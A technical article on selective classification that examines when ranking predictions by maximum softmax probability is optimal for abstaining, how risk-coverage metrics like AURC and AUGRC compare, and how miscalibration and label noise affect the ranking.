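# Maximum softmax probability for deciding when to abstain: when its ranking is optimal and when miscalibration breaks it

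## How a classifier abstains by its top softmax probability

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. An ordinary classifier always answers. In medical diagnosis or driving, a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer, so engineers may let the classifier abstain and pass the input to a person or an older system. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. An input can be ambiguous, because it lies where two classes overlap, or novel, because it resembles nothing in the training data.

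Either way the system needs a score for each prediction, and the usual one costs nothing extra because the network computes it anyway. A neural network with $C$ classes produces $C$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\sigma_k(z) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}}$$

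A classifier's largest softmax output is its maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give softmax outputs of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the MSP is 0.84. If the top logit rises from 3 to 4, the MSP rises to 0.94.

That steepness comes from the exponential. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of networks' high confidence in wrong answers to it. The paper reports an average MSP of 91% when a handwritten-digit classifier was given random noise. Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

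The classifier answers if its MSP is at least a fixed threshold $t$ and abstains otherwise. The classifier and this rule together make up a selective classifier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, pointed out that several research communities, including those working on misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification, share the goal of filtering out errors by a confidence score, but each uses its own tests and baselines.

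### Ordering the predictions and choosing the cut-off

MSP ranks the predictions, and the threshold sets the cutoff. Squaring every MSP and the threshold changes the values but not their order, so the system accepts exactly the same predictions. For abstention, then, only the order of the MSP values matters, at least as long as someone can choose a new threshold on labelled data.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm for choosing the threshold that works with any score. The user sets a target error rate and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The algorithm sorts a labelled sample by score and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. It lowers the threshold to accept more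 examples if the bound is below the target, and raises it otherwise. A sample of $m$ examples requires about $\log_2 m$ steps, and the algorithm divides the acceptable probability by the number of steps so that the guarantee covers them all.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was right 93.5% of the time. With a target of 1% error and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, the selective classifier answered on 78.6% of the held-out images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered on 96%.

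But no threshold can correct a bad ranking. If a wrong prediction has an MSP of 0.95 and a right one has 0.80, every threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one. The guarantee still holds with a bad score, but the classifier leaves more inputs unanswered. Geifman and El-Yaniv add in a footnote that a severely skewed score can also put the bound far from the target. Most of the research and debate about MSP therefore concerns the ranking.

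### Measuring the order

For example, a classifier might make five predictions with MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, of which the second and fifth are wrong. As the threshold falls, the classifier accepts the five predictions one at a time.

| Threshold | Prediction let in | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 1/2 |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 1/3 |
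| 0.80 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the selective classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Ideally, risk falls as coverage decreases. Here, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 instead doubles the selective risk from 1/4 to 1/2, because it removes two correct predictions but keeps the wrong one at 0.95.

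The most common summary of the curve is the area under it, AURC, where lower is better. On a finite test set, AURC is the average of the selective risks in the last column, which is 0.297 here. A perfect order would put the three correct predictions first, giving risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5 and an AURC of 0.130. That is still above zero because full coverage includes the two errors.

Subtracting the perfect score gives the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is 0.167 here. The subtraction removes less of the classifier's accuracy from the comparison than one might expect. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, so on these five predictions it has an E-AURC of 0.4 − 0.130 = 0.270. On a large test set with 5% errors, an equally useless order has an E-AURC of only about 0.05. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divided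 the excess by the excess of a random order:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A perfect order now scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the accuracy. An order worse than random scores above 1. The five predictions score 0.167/0.270, or 0.62, which is poor because it is more than halfway from perfect to random.

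AUROC does not depend on coverage. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Higher is better, and random scores give 0.5. Three right and two wrong predictions make six right-wrong pairs. The wrong prediction at 0.60 scores below all three right ones, and the wrong one at 0.95 scores below only one of them, so four pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

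These measures can disagree, partly because AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks its predictions. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two hypothetical models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor could act only on B's higher-confidence predictions and be right every time, on 40% of the shares. A's confidence gives no way to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. AUROC is therefore 1 for B and 0.5 for A, but AURC is far better for A, at 0.05 against roughly 0.23, because A makes so few errors.

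Jaeger and colleagues saw the same mixture as an advantage. Some methods for producing a confidence score also change the classifier, and therefore which errors the score has to catch. A method that made the classifier worse by adding easily detected mistakes could raise its AUROC, whereas AURC would penalize the extra errors. Both arguments seem right, since AUROC or NAURC suits judging a score on a given classifier, while AURC suits judging the whole system.

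*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The two arguments are compatible, because they answer different needs: AUROC or NAURC for judging a score on a given classifier, AURC for judging the whole system."*

Disagreement also arises on a single classifier, where differences in accuracy can't be the cause. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites AURC as a weighted error rate. Each error has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with the same or lower confidence. The weights average one but grow without limit towards the top of the confidence ranking. As the table shows, an error that enters early stays in every later row, and in the early rows it is averaged over few predictions. With five predictions, an error in first place adds 0.457 to AURC, one in second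 place 0.257, and one in last place 0.040.

If the two errors move from second and fifth place to third and fourth, four of the six pairs are still in the correct order, so AUROC stays at 0.67. But AURC drops from 0.297 to 0.247, and NAURC from 0.62 to 0.43.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this heavy weight on confident errors as a defect. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, which gives the rate of undetected failures across everything the system processes. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

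$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Both orders of the five predictions have an AUGRC of 0.16, against 0.08 for a perfect order. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC, because the other method made a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Label noise aside, such errors matter to someone who plans to answer only the safest tenth of inputs, and for that user the selective risk at the intended coverage is more informative than any area under a curve.

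### Calibration and two senses of overconfidence

All of these measures use only the order of the confidences, whereas calibration concerns their values. To describe calibration, we start with the correctness probability, which is the true probability, given the input, that the classifier's prediction is right. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because identical inputs can have different labels. If a smudged digit is a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in the rest, a classifier that answers "1" has a correctness probability of 0.7 on that input.

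A classifier has pointwise calibration if its confidence on every input equals its correctness probability on that input. Marginal calibration is a much weaker condition, requiring only that a share $p$ of all predictions made with confidence $p$ are right. For example, suppose a classifier's confidence is always 0.8, but its correctness probability is 0.95 on half of the inputs and 0.65 on the other half. Its marginal calibration is perfect, since 80% of its answers are right, but its confidence is wrong on every input.

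Test sets rarely allow a check of pointwise calibration, which would require many labels for the same input. The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, addresses the marginal kind. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

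Galil and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, but two are enough for the five predictions. The three predictions above 0.85 have an average confidence of 0.947 and an accuracy of 0.667. The other two have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.50. Weighting the gaps of 0.28 and 0.20 by each bin's share of the predictions, three fifths and two fifths, gives an ECE of about 0.25. In the share-price example, Model A has an ECE of zero and Model B has an ECE of 0.40, even though Model B is more useful for abstaining.

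"Overconfident" has two meanings in this literature. In the absolute sense, a classifier is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the reverse case. The five predictions average 0.85 in confidence and 0.60 in accuracy, so they are overconfident in this sense. In the relative sense, a prediction is overconfident when it ranks higher than its probability of being correct warrants. Suppose the prediction at 0.95 has a 0.70 probability of being correct and the one at 0.80 has a 0.75 probability. Both are overconfident in the absolute sense, but the first also ranks above a prediction that is more likely to be correct, and only this ranking error harms selection. One wrong answer at 0.95 does not show that a prediction is ranked too high, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier errs on one in twenty such predictions. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven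 Reliability*, treats calibration and ranking as separate problems.

### Where the baseline came from

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine for reading damaged or noisy print, with one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. The design minimised either the expected loss from the machine's decisions or the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the general relation between errors and rejections under the optimal rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) summarises that rule as rejecting an input whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold.

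Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, and neural networks supplied a substitute. In *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons*, De Stefano, Tortorella and Luigi Cordella (1995) added a reject option to an already trained network and tested it on about 300,000 printed and handwritten characters. *Reliability Parameters to Improve Combination Strategies in Multi-Expert Systems* (Cordella, Foggia and colleagues, 1999) described two scores computed from a network's outputs: the largest output, meant to catch inputs unlike the training data, and its lead over the second largest, meant to catch inputs between two classes. These networks did not use a softmax, so each output could move freely between 0 and 1, and an input unlike the training data could leave all of them near 0. Softmax outputs must sum to one, so with $C$ classes the MSP is always at least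 $1/C$, which is one half for two classes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel made MSP the standard baseline for deep networks. They measured how well it separates right from wrong predictions and found an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100. The average MSP of the wrong predictions was far too high, at 86%, 80% and 66% respectively, but the right predictions usually scored higher still. These results come from small networks from 2016, and later work complicates them.

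A year later, Geifman and El-Yaniv named the same score "softmax response" and noted that it had been in the field's folklore for years. They wrote that they knew of no rigorous explanation for it, and offered only an intuition based on the activity of individual neurons. Cattelan and Silva observe that Chow's rule explains the score when the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, because no other score can then order the predictions better.

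## Theory: when ranking by the top probability is optimal

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares two costs at each input. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, an abstention costs $\varepsilon$, and the designer knows the true probability of every class given the input $x$. The best answer is the most probable class. It is wrong with probability $1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid x)$, so that is also the average cost of answering. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when

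$$\max_k P(Y=k \mid x) > 1-\varepsilon$$

and dearer when the top probability is below $1-\varepsilon$. At equality, either choice will do. If an abstention costs 0.25, the classifier should answer whenever its best class has more than a 75% chance of being right. With two classes the best class always has a chance of at least 50%, so abstaining never pays if it costs more than half as much as an error.

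With a trained network, the designer doesn't know the true probabilities, and the network's answer may not even be the most probable class. A selector has to take the answer as it comes. Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer and

$$\eta_h(x) = P(Y = h(x)\mid x)$$

for its correctness probability. By the same comparison of costs, the classifier should answer when $\eta_h(x) > 1-\varepsilon$. If $h$ always picks the most probable class, this is Chow's rule again. If it doesn't, the two can be far apart. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a wolf with probability 0.9 and a husky with probability 0.1, and the network answers "husky". The top class probability is 0.9, but the answer is right only one time in ten, and a good selector rejects it.

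### Why one ranking is best at every coverage

Many users want a classifier to answer a fixed share of inputs and have no set penalty for abstaining. Bayes-optimal selection then accepts predictions in decreasing order of $\eta_h$ until it reaches that share. An exchange argument proves that no other selection at that share makes fewer errors in expectation.

The selective risk of a set of accepted inputs is one minus their average correctness probability $\eta_h$. Let $A^*$ be the share $c$ of inputs with the highest $\eta_h$, and let $A$ be any other set with the same coverage. Both sets have total probability $c$, so the inputs found only in $A^*$ have the same total probability as those found only in $A$. Every input in $A^*$ has an $\eta_h$ at least as high as every input outside it, so replacing the inputs found only in $A$ with those found only in $A^*$ turns $A$ into $A^*$ without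 lowering the average. $A^*$ therefore has the lowest selective risk possible at coverage $c$. This holds for every $c$, and raising $c$ only adds inputs to $A^*$, so ranking by $\eta_h$ is optimal at all coverages at once.

If a classifier is right with probability 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 on three equally large groups of inputs, accepting the best two groups gives a selective risk of (0.05 + 0.20)/2, or 0.125. Accepting the first and third groups instead gives (0.05 + 0.40)/2, or 0.225. Answering everything gives 0.217, so a selector with this one ranking mistake abstains on a third of the inputs and still has a higher error rate than no selector.

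The Bayes-optimal ranking minimises the selective risk at each coverage, so it minimises both AURC and AUGRC. For a fixed classifier, AUGRC falls as AUROC rises, so the same ranking also has the highest expected AUROC. This settles part of the dispute about summary measures, because all three have the same optimal ranking even though they weight ranking mistakes differently.

### Three problems with one form of solution

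Chow's rule requires a number for how bad abstaining is compared with making an error, and often nobody can give one. A hospital may be unable to say how many hours of a radiologist's time would be as bad as a missed tumour, yet know that it wants at most 1% errors, or that its radiologists can review a fifth of the scans. Each of these limits defines a different optimisation problem from Chow's, and for a long time only Chow's had a general solution. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) solved the other two in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* and proved that all three lead to the same kind of selector.

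Their result uses the conditional risk $r(x)$, the expected loss from the classifier's answer at $x$. When every error costs the same, $r(x) = 1-\eta_h(x)$. The optimal selector accepts every input with $r(x)$ below a threshold $\alpha$, rejects every input above it, and accepts inputs exactly at the threshold with some probability $\nu$. The three groups give an example of each case. Only the values of $\alpha$ and $\nu$ depend on the problem.

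| What the user fixes | What the selector accepts | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention costs 0.25 | the 0.95 and 0.80 groups | 66.7% | 0.125 |
| Coverage of at least 50% | the 0.95 group and half of the 0.80 group | 50% | 0.100 |
| Selective risk of at most 0.15 | the 0.95 and 0.80 groups and a fifth of the 0.60 group | 73.3% | 0.150 |

To meet a target risk, the selector first accepts every input whose conditional risk is below the target. It then adds the remaining inputs in order of increasing risk until their total excess over the target equals the total margin by which the first inputs fall below it. In the table, the 0.95 group's risk is 0.10 below the target and the 0.80 group's is 0.05 above it, so accepting both leaves a margin of 0.05. The 0.60 group's risk is 0.25 above the target, so the selector can accept only a fifth of that group.

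For a user who wants at most 15% errors, the right MSP threshold is 0.60. The limit applies to the average error over all accepted answers, so the low error rate of the safer answers offsets the higher error rate of the riskier ones. A threshold of 0.85 would accept only the 0.95 group and leave two thirds of the inputs unanswered, even with perfect probabilities.

The random acceptance at the boundary matters only when many inputs share exactly the same risk, as they do in these groups. If the risk varies continuously over the inputs, a plain threshold is enough.

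Franc and colleagues also show that if the designer may choose the classifier too, the Bayes classifier, which gives the answer with the lowest expected loss at every input, is optimal for all three problems. The optimal selector has the same form for any fixed classifier, however poor, as long as $r(x)$ is the risk of that classifier's own answers. The case of a fixed classifier is the one that matters for MSP, since engineers usually add a selector to an already trained network. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search takes the score as given, and this result fills that gap by showing that thresholding a score is the right form of solution if the score puts the inputs in the right order.

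### What MSP has to get right

The optimal selector uses the conditional risk only to compare inputs, so any score with the same order can replace it once someone adjusts the threshold. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score. For MSP and equally costly errors, their definition becomes a condition on every pair of inputs:

$$\eta_h(x) > \eta_h(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{MSP}(x) > \text{MSP}(x')$$

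The exchange argument shows that this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, except on sets of inputs with zero probability. If MSP ranks some less reliable inputs above more reliable ones, a threshold between them accepts the less reliable inputs and rejects the others. Swapping equal probability mass between the two groups then lowers the risk without changing coverage. Ties between inputs with different correctness probabilities also do harm, because no threshold can separate them.

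Several stronger conditions guarantee this one. The strongest, given by Cattelan and Silva, is that the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities of all the classes at every input, which is far more than selection requires.

Pointwise calibration requires only that the MSP equal the probability that the answer is correct, so the outputs for the other classes can be wrong. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and the softmax outputs are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The classifier answers with the first class, which is not the most probable one, but its confidence of 0.40 is exactly right. If its confidence is exactly right on every input, the ranking is optimal even though the classifier is not. Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, a paper on answering questions about videos with sound, prove that MSP achieves the lowest possible AURC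 under pointwise calibration, which they call strong calibration. Marginal calibration is not enough, because it constrains only the average correctness probability over inputs that share a confidence.

The ranking is optimal under an even weaker condition, that MSP is a strictly increasing function of the correctness probability. Confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 on the three groups are all too high, the last by 0.30, but the selector still makes the best choice at every coverage. Even inputs with the same correctness probability can have different MSPs, as long as inputs with a higher correctness probability always have a higher MSP than inputs with a lower one.

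Tran and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they describe MSP in their abstract as Bayes-optimal "only under strong calibration". Their theorem proves that strong calibration is sufficient, and the confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 show that it isn't necessary. A score with a lower mean squared error in predicting correctness is closer to the correctness probabilities, but it can still give a worse ranking, contrary to their argument that its ranking is closer to the optimal one. Confidences of 0.95, 0.69 and 0.71 on the three groups have a mean squared distance of 0.008 from the correctness probabilities, against 0.040 for the overconfident set. Yet they rank the third group above the second, which produces the selective risk of 0.225 at two-thirds coverage.

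*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when the ordering condition fails across classes. Suppose a network is much more overconfident about cats than about dogs, so that a "cat" prediction at 0.90 is right 70% of the time and a "dog" prediction at 0.85 is right 80% of the time. A single threshold can't accept the dog and reject the cat, but separate thresholds can. They still can't correct a wrong order among predictions of the same class.

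### The same ranking as a likelihood-ratio test

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the optimal ranking from hypothesis testing. They treat each prediction as a choice between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), the rule that accepts an input when $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ is above a threshold accepts wrong predictions least often among all rules that reject the same share of right ones.

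Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the correctness probability. If $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

$$\eta_h(x) = \frac{\pi\, p_c(x)}{\pi\, p_c(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_w(x)}$$

and dividing by $1-\eta_h(x)$ gives the odds of a right answer:

$$\frac{\eta_h(x)}{1-\eta_h(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

The factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the same for all inputs, and odds rise with probability, so ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking by $\eta_h$. In the three groups, the odds are 19, 4 and 1.5, the overall accuracy is 0.783, and the likelihood ratios are about 5.26, 1.11 and 0.41. If MSP is pointwise calibrated, it equals $\eta_h$ and is therefore an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

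The lemma fixes the share of correct predictions that the rule rejects, whereas selective classification fixes coverage. Heng and Soh move from one to the other without an argument, but a short one exists. Suppose some selector had the same coverage as the likelihood-ratio rule but accepted fewer wrong predictions. It would then have to accept more correct ones. We could make it reject extra inputs until it rejected as many correct predictions as the likelihood-ratio rule does, and it would still accept fewer wrong ones, which the lemma rules out.

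The likelihood ratio suggests ways to build a score without using the softmax, for example by estimating the two densities from training examples that the classifier got right and wrong. It also gives a way to analyse other scores. Heng and Soh consider the margin between the two largest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest softmax outputs. With two classes this is the log-odds of the top class, so the margin and MSP give the same ranking. With more classes, the margin also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Writing $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two largest softmax outputs and $L$ for the sum of the rest,

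$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} = \frac{d_1}{1-d_1}\left(1+\frac{L}{d_2}\right)$$

According to their theorem, the margin is optimal when $L$ is much smaller than $d_2$, but the proof shows this only approximately, because the last factor still varies between inputs. The approximation can fail badly. Suppose the softmax outputs are exactly right. One input has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, with zero for the rest, while another has 0.40 for the top class and 0.10 for each of six others. MSP correctly ranks the first input higher, because its top class is more likely to be right. The margin ranks the second higher, because its top class is further ahead of the runner-up. Since MSP is already optimal when the outputs are exact, any advantage of the margin over MSP on real networks must come from errors in the softmax outputs.

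### Unequal costs and missing classes

All of this assumes that every error carries the same loss, and Chow's 1970 analysis treats only that case. With unequal losses, the optimal selector still ranks by conditional risk, but that risk no longer equals one minus the probability of being correct. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The classifier calls one patient healthy with a 95% chance of being right, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. It calls another patient ill with a 70% chance of being right, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. The second answer is safer to accept, although its MSP is much lower.

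Both answers in this example have the lowest expected loss for their patients, and both confidences are exact, so better calibration wouldn't help. Franc and colleagues instead use the estimated class probabilities to compute the conditional risk and rank by that. With three or more classes, this requires more from the network than an accurate top probability, because the expected loss from an error also depends on how likely each of the other classes is.

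Whether the ranking is correct also depends on the inputs the system receives. If only the mix of inputs changes, and the class probabilities at each input stay the same, then $\eta_h$ does not change either. A ranking that was correct everywhere remains correct, though the old threshold may give a different coverage and error rate. But training gives little reason to expect a correct ranking in regions where the network saw no data. Inputs from classes absent from training break the condition, because every available answer is wrong while the MSP is still at least $1/C$. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) studies models that include such inputs.

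### Why the perfect order is out of reach

The perfect order used by E-AURC and NAURC requires knowing which predictions are right. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, an oracle with that knowledge has selective accuracy 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$.

When labels are noisy, no score computed from the input can rank every correct prediction above every wrong one. A fifth of the predictions in the 0.80 group are wrong, but nothing in the inputs distinguishes them from the rest. If two identical photographs have different labels, the classifier gives both the same answer and the same score, though the answer is right for only one. The oracle can order them correctly only because it uses the labels.

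The gap between the oracle and MSP at coverage $c$ therefore splits exactly into two parts. Write $A_c$ for the inputs that MSP accepts, $A_c^*$ for those that Bayes-optimal selection accepts, and $\text{acc}^{\text{oracle}}(c)$ for the oracle's accuracy:

$$\Delta(c) = \bigl(\text{acc}^{\text{oracle}}(c) - E[\eta_h \mid A_c^*]\bigr) + \bigl(E[\eta_h \mid A_c^*] - E[\eta_h \mid A_c]\bigr)$$

The first bracket is the best possible selector's risk minus the oracle's, and the second is the risk MSP adds by ranking inputs wrongly. In the three-group example at two-thirds coverage, the oracle makes no errors and Bayes-optimal selection has a risk of 0.125. If MSP swaps the second and third groups, its gap to the oracle is 0.225. Even the best possible selector would have 0.125 of that gap, and the other 0.100 comes from MSP's ranking error.

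E-AURC, which averages over all coverages, splits in the same way. On a large sample from the three groups, the swapped ranking has an E-AURC of 0.117 and the best possible ranking has 0.082, so no ranking could remove about 70% of the swapped ranking's E-AURC. In NAURC, where 0 is supposed to mean perfect, the best possible ranking scores 0.43 and the swapped one 0.61. Comparing two confidence scores on the same classifier and data is still fair, because the lowest achievable value is the same for both. Comparing NAURC across datasets is riskier, since a higher value may only reflect noisier labels.

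If the label is a fixed function of the input, $\eta_h$ is always 0 or 1, so Bayes-optimal selection matches the oracle and the whole gap is a ranking loss. This holds even for a very weak classifier, because the oracle's curve already accounts for the classifier's accuracy.

### A five-term bound, and a case that breaks it

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to break the gap down further so that engineers can see which part of a system to improve. Their bound is a sum of five terms, which they define for two classes, 0 and 1, with $\eta(x) = P(Y=1\mid x)$.

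| Term | Definition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | average of $1-\max\{\eta, 1-\eta\}$ over $A_c$ | errors that even the Bayes classifier makes |
| Approximation | average of $\lvert\eta_h-\eta\rvert$ over $A_c$ | distance of the classifier from the Bayes classifier |
| Ranking | $E[\eta_h\mid A_c^*]-E[\eta_h\mid A_c]$ | loss from accepting the wrong inputs |
| Statistical | a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | chance variation with $n$ test examples, at confidence $1-\delta$ |
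| Miscellaneous | optimisation error plus an allowance for shift | imperfect training and changed inputs |

The ranking term equals the ranking loss in the two-part split, but the approximation term is a problem. The theorem includes a version without sampling error, in which the first three terms alone bound the true gap. A simple case contradicts this version. Suppose $P(Y=1\mid x)$ is 0.3 at every input and the classifier always predicts 1. Its accuracy is then 0.3 on any set of inputs. At a coverage of 0.3, the oracle would accept only correct predictions and have an accuracy of 1, so the gap is 0.7.

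The Bayes-noise term is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The ranking term is zero because all inputs are equally reliable. The approximation term is also zero because $\eta_h$ and $\eta$ are equal for a classifier that predicts 1. The bound is therefore 0.3, less than half of the actual gap. The detailed proof in the paper's appendix uses the same approximation term, so this is not just a misprint in the main text.

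As written, the term doesn't measure distance from the Bayes classifier. It is zero whenever the classifier predicts 1, even if 1 is the less likely label. When the classifier predicts 0, the term is $\lvert 1-2\eta\rvert$, which is large when one label is much more likely than the other. If $\eta = P(Y=1\mid x)$ is 0.1, the term is 0.8 for predicting 0, even though 0 is the best possible answer.

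The first step of the proof is also wrong, because an overall accuracy of $a$ does not imply that at least a share $a$ of inputs have a correctness probability of exactly 1. The counterexample has no such inputs. When labels are noisy, an accuracy of 0.3 can come from a 0.3 chance of being correct on every input instead of certainty on 30% of them.

One repair is to replace the approximation term with the average of $\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}-\eta_h$, the accuracy that the classifier loses relative to the Bayes classifier. In the counterexample this average is 0.4, and the bound becomes 0.7, equal to the gap. The repaired inequality always holds, but trivially. Over the inputs that MSP accepts, the Bayes-noise and repaired approximation terms add up to the selective risk. This risk is never smaller than the gap, because the oracle's accuracy is at most 1. Adding the ranking term then counts the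 ranking loss twice. For the three groups with the swapped ranking, the repaired bound is 0.325 at two-thirds coverage, while the true gap is 0.225.

Averaging the Bayes-noise and repaired approximation terms over $A_c^*$ instead of $A_c$ removes the double counting. The two terms then add up to the risk of Bayes-optimal selection, and adding the ranking term gives the exact gap at any coverage up to the classifier's accuracy. For the three groups, this gives 0.125 + 0.100. At higher coverages the sum exceeds the gap, because even the oracle has to accept some errors.

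Another slip in the appendix matters at low coverage. The appendix bounds the ranking term by the total probability of the inputs in exactly one of $A_c$ and $A_c^*$, but the correct bound divides this by $2c$. If a selector with 10% coverage wrongly accepts 1% of all inputs and wrongly rejects another 1%, the appendix's bound is 2 percentage points, but the accuracy of the selector's answers can fall by up to 10.

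The paper's experiments don't rely on the inequality. Rabanser and Papernot trained classifiers on a synthetic problem with two interlocking crescents of points and found that selective accuracy fell further below the oracle's as they added noise to the points. They also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on the 10%, 25% and 50% of images whose human labels were noisiest, and selective accuracy was lower where the labels were noisier. That fits the argument about noisy labels, but such images may also be harder to rank, so a better ranking might recover part of the drop.

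They also report that larger networks come closer to the oracle on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, and conclude that limited capacity is a major cause of the gap. This is weaker evidence about ranking because the gap tends to shrink as accuracy rises, even when the score is useless, and because a weak classifier has no gap if the labels are noiseless and its ranking is correct.

Measuring the two parts of the gap on real data requires several independent labels for each input, as does checking pointwise calibration. The share of labels that agree with the classifier's answer estimates $\eta_h$, at least if the annotators disagree in the same way as the labels that count as correct. Without repeated labels, a tester can still put a lower bound on MSP's ranking loss by finding a better score for the same classifier. If another score has a selective risk 2 points lower at the same coverage,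 then MSP's ranking loss there is at least 2 points, apart from sampling error. Franc and colleagues give one way to look for such a score, which is to train a second model to predict the classifier's loss from the input. With squared error, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction converges to the conditional risk.

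## Theory: which calibration errors change the ranking

A network can rank its predictions optimally even when its confidences are far too high, and it can rank them badly despite passing a calibration test. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, note that calibration constrains averages over many inputs, while deciding when to abstain requires comparing individual inputs.

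### Wrong values in the right order

Xia and colleagues describe a classifier that computes the true class probabilities but reports the largest one raised to the 1000th power as its confidence. For the previous section's three groups, with correctness probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the reported confidences are about $5\times10^{-23}$, $10^{-97}$ and $10^{-222}$. These are useless as probabilities, but their order is correct, so the selection is optimal at every coverage.

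Raising the confidences to the 1000th power makes the classifier extremely underconfident. Taking the 1000th root makes it overconfident, with confidences of 0.99995, 0.99978 and 0.99949, and the order is still correct. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a strictly increasing map of the score changes neither AUROC nor the risk-coverage curve.

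On a computer, rounding can also create ties. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the two lower groups' 1000th powers would both round to zero and tie. Real networks can have a milder form of this problem. With two classes, a 32-bit softmax rounds the MSP to exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds the other by about 17, so all such predictions tie. Ranking by the difference between the two logits avoids these ties.

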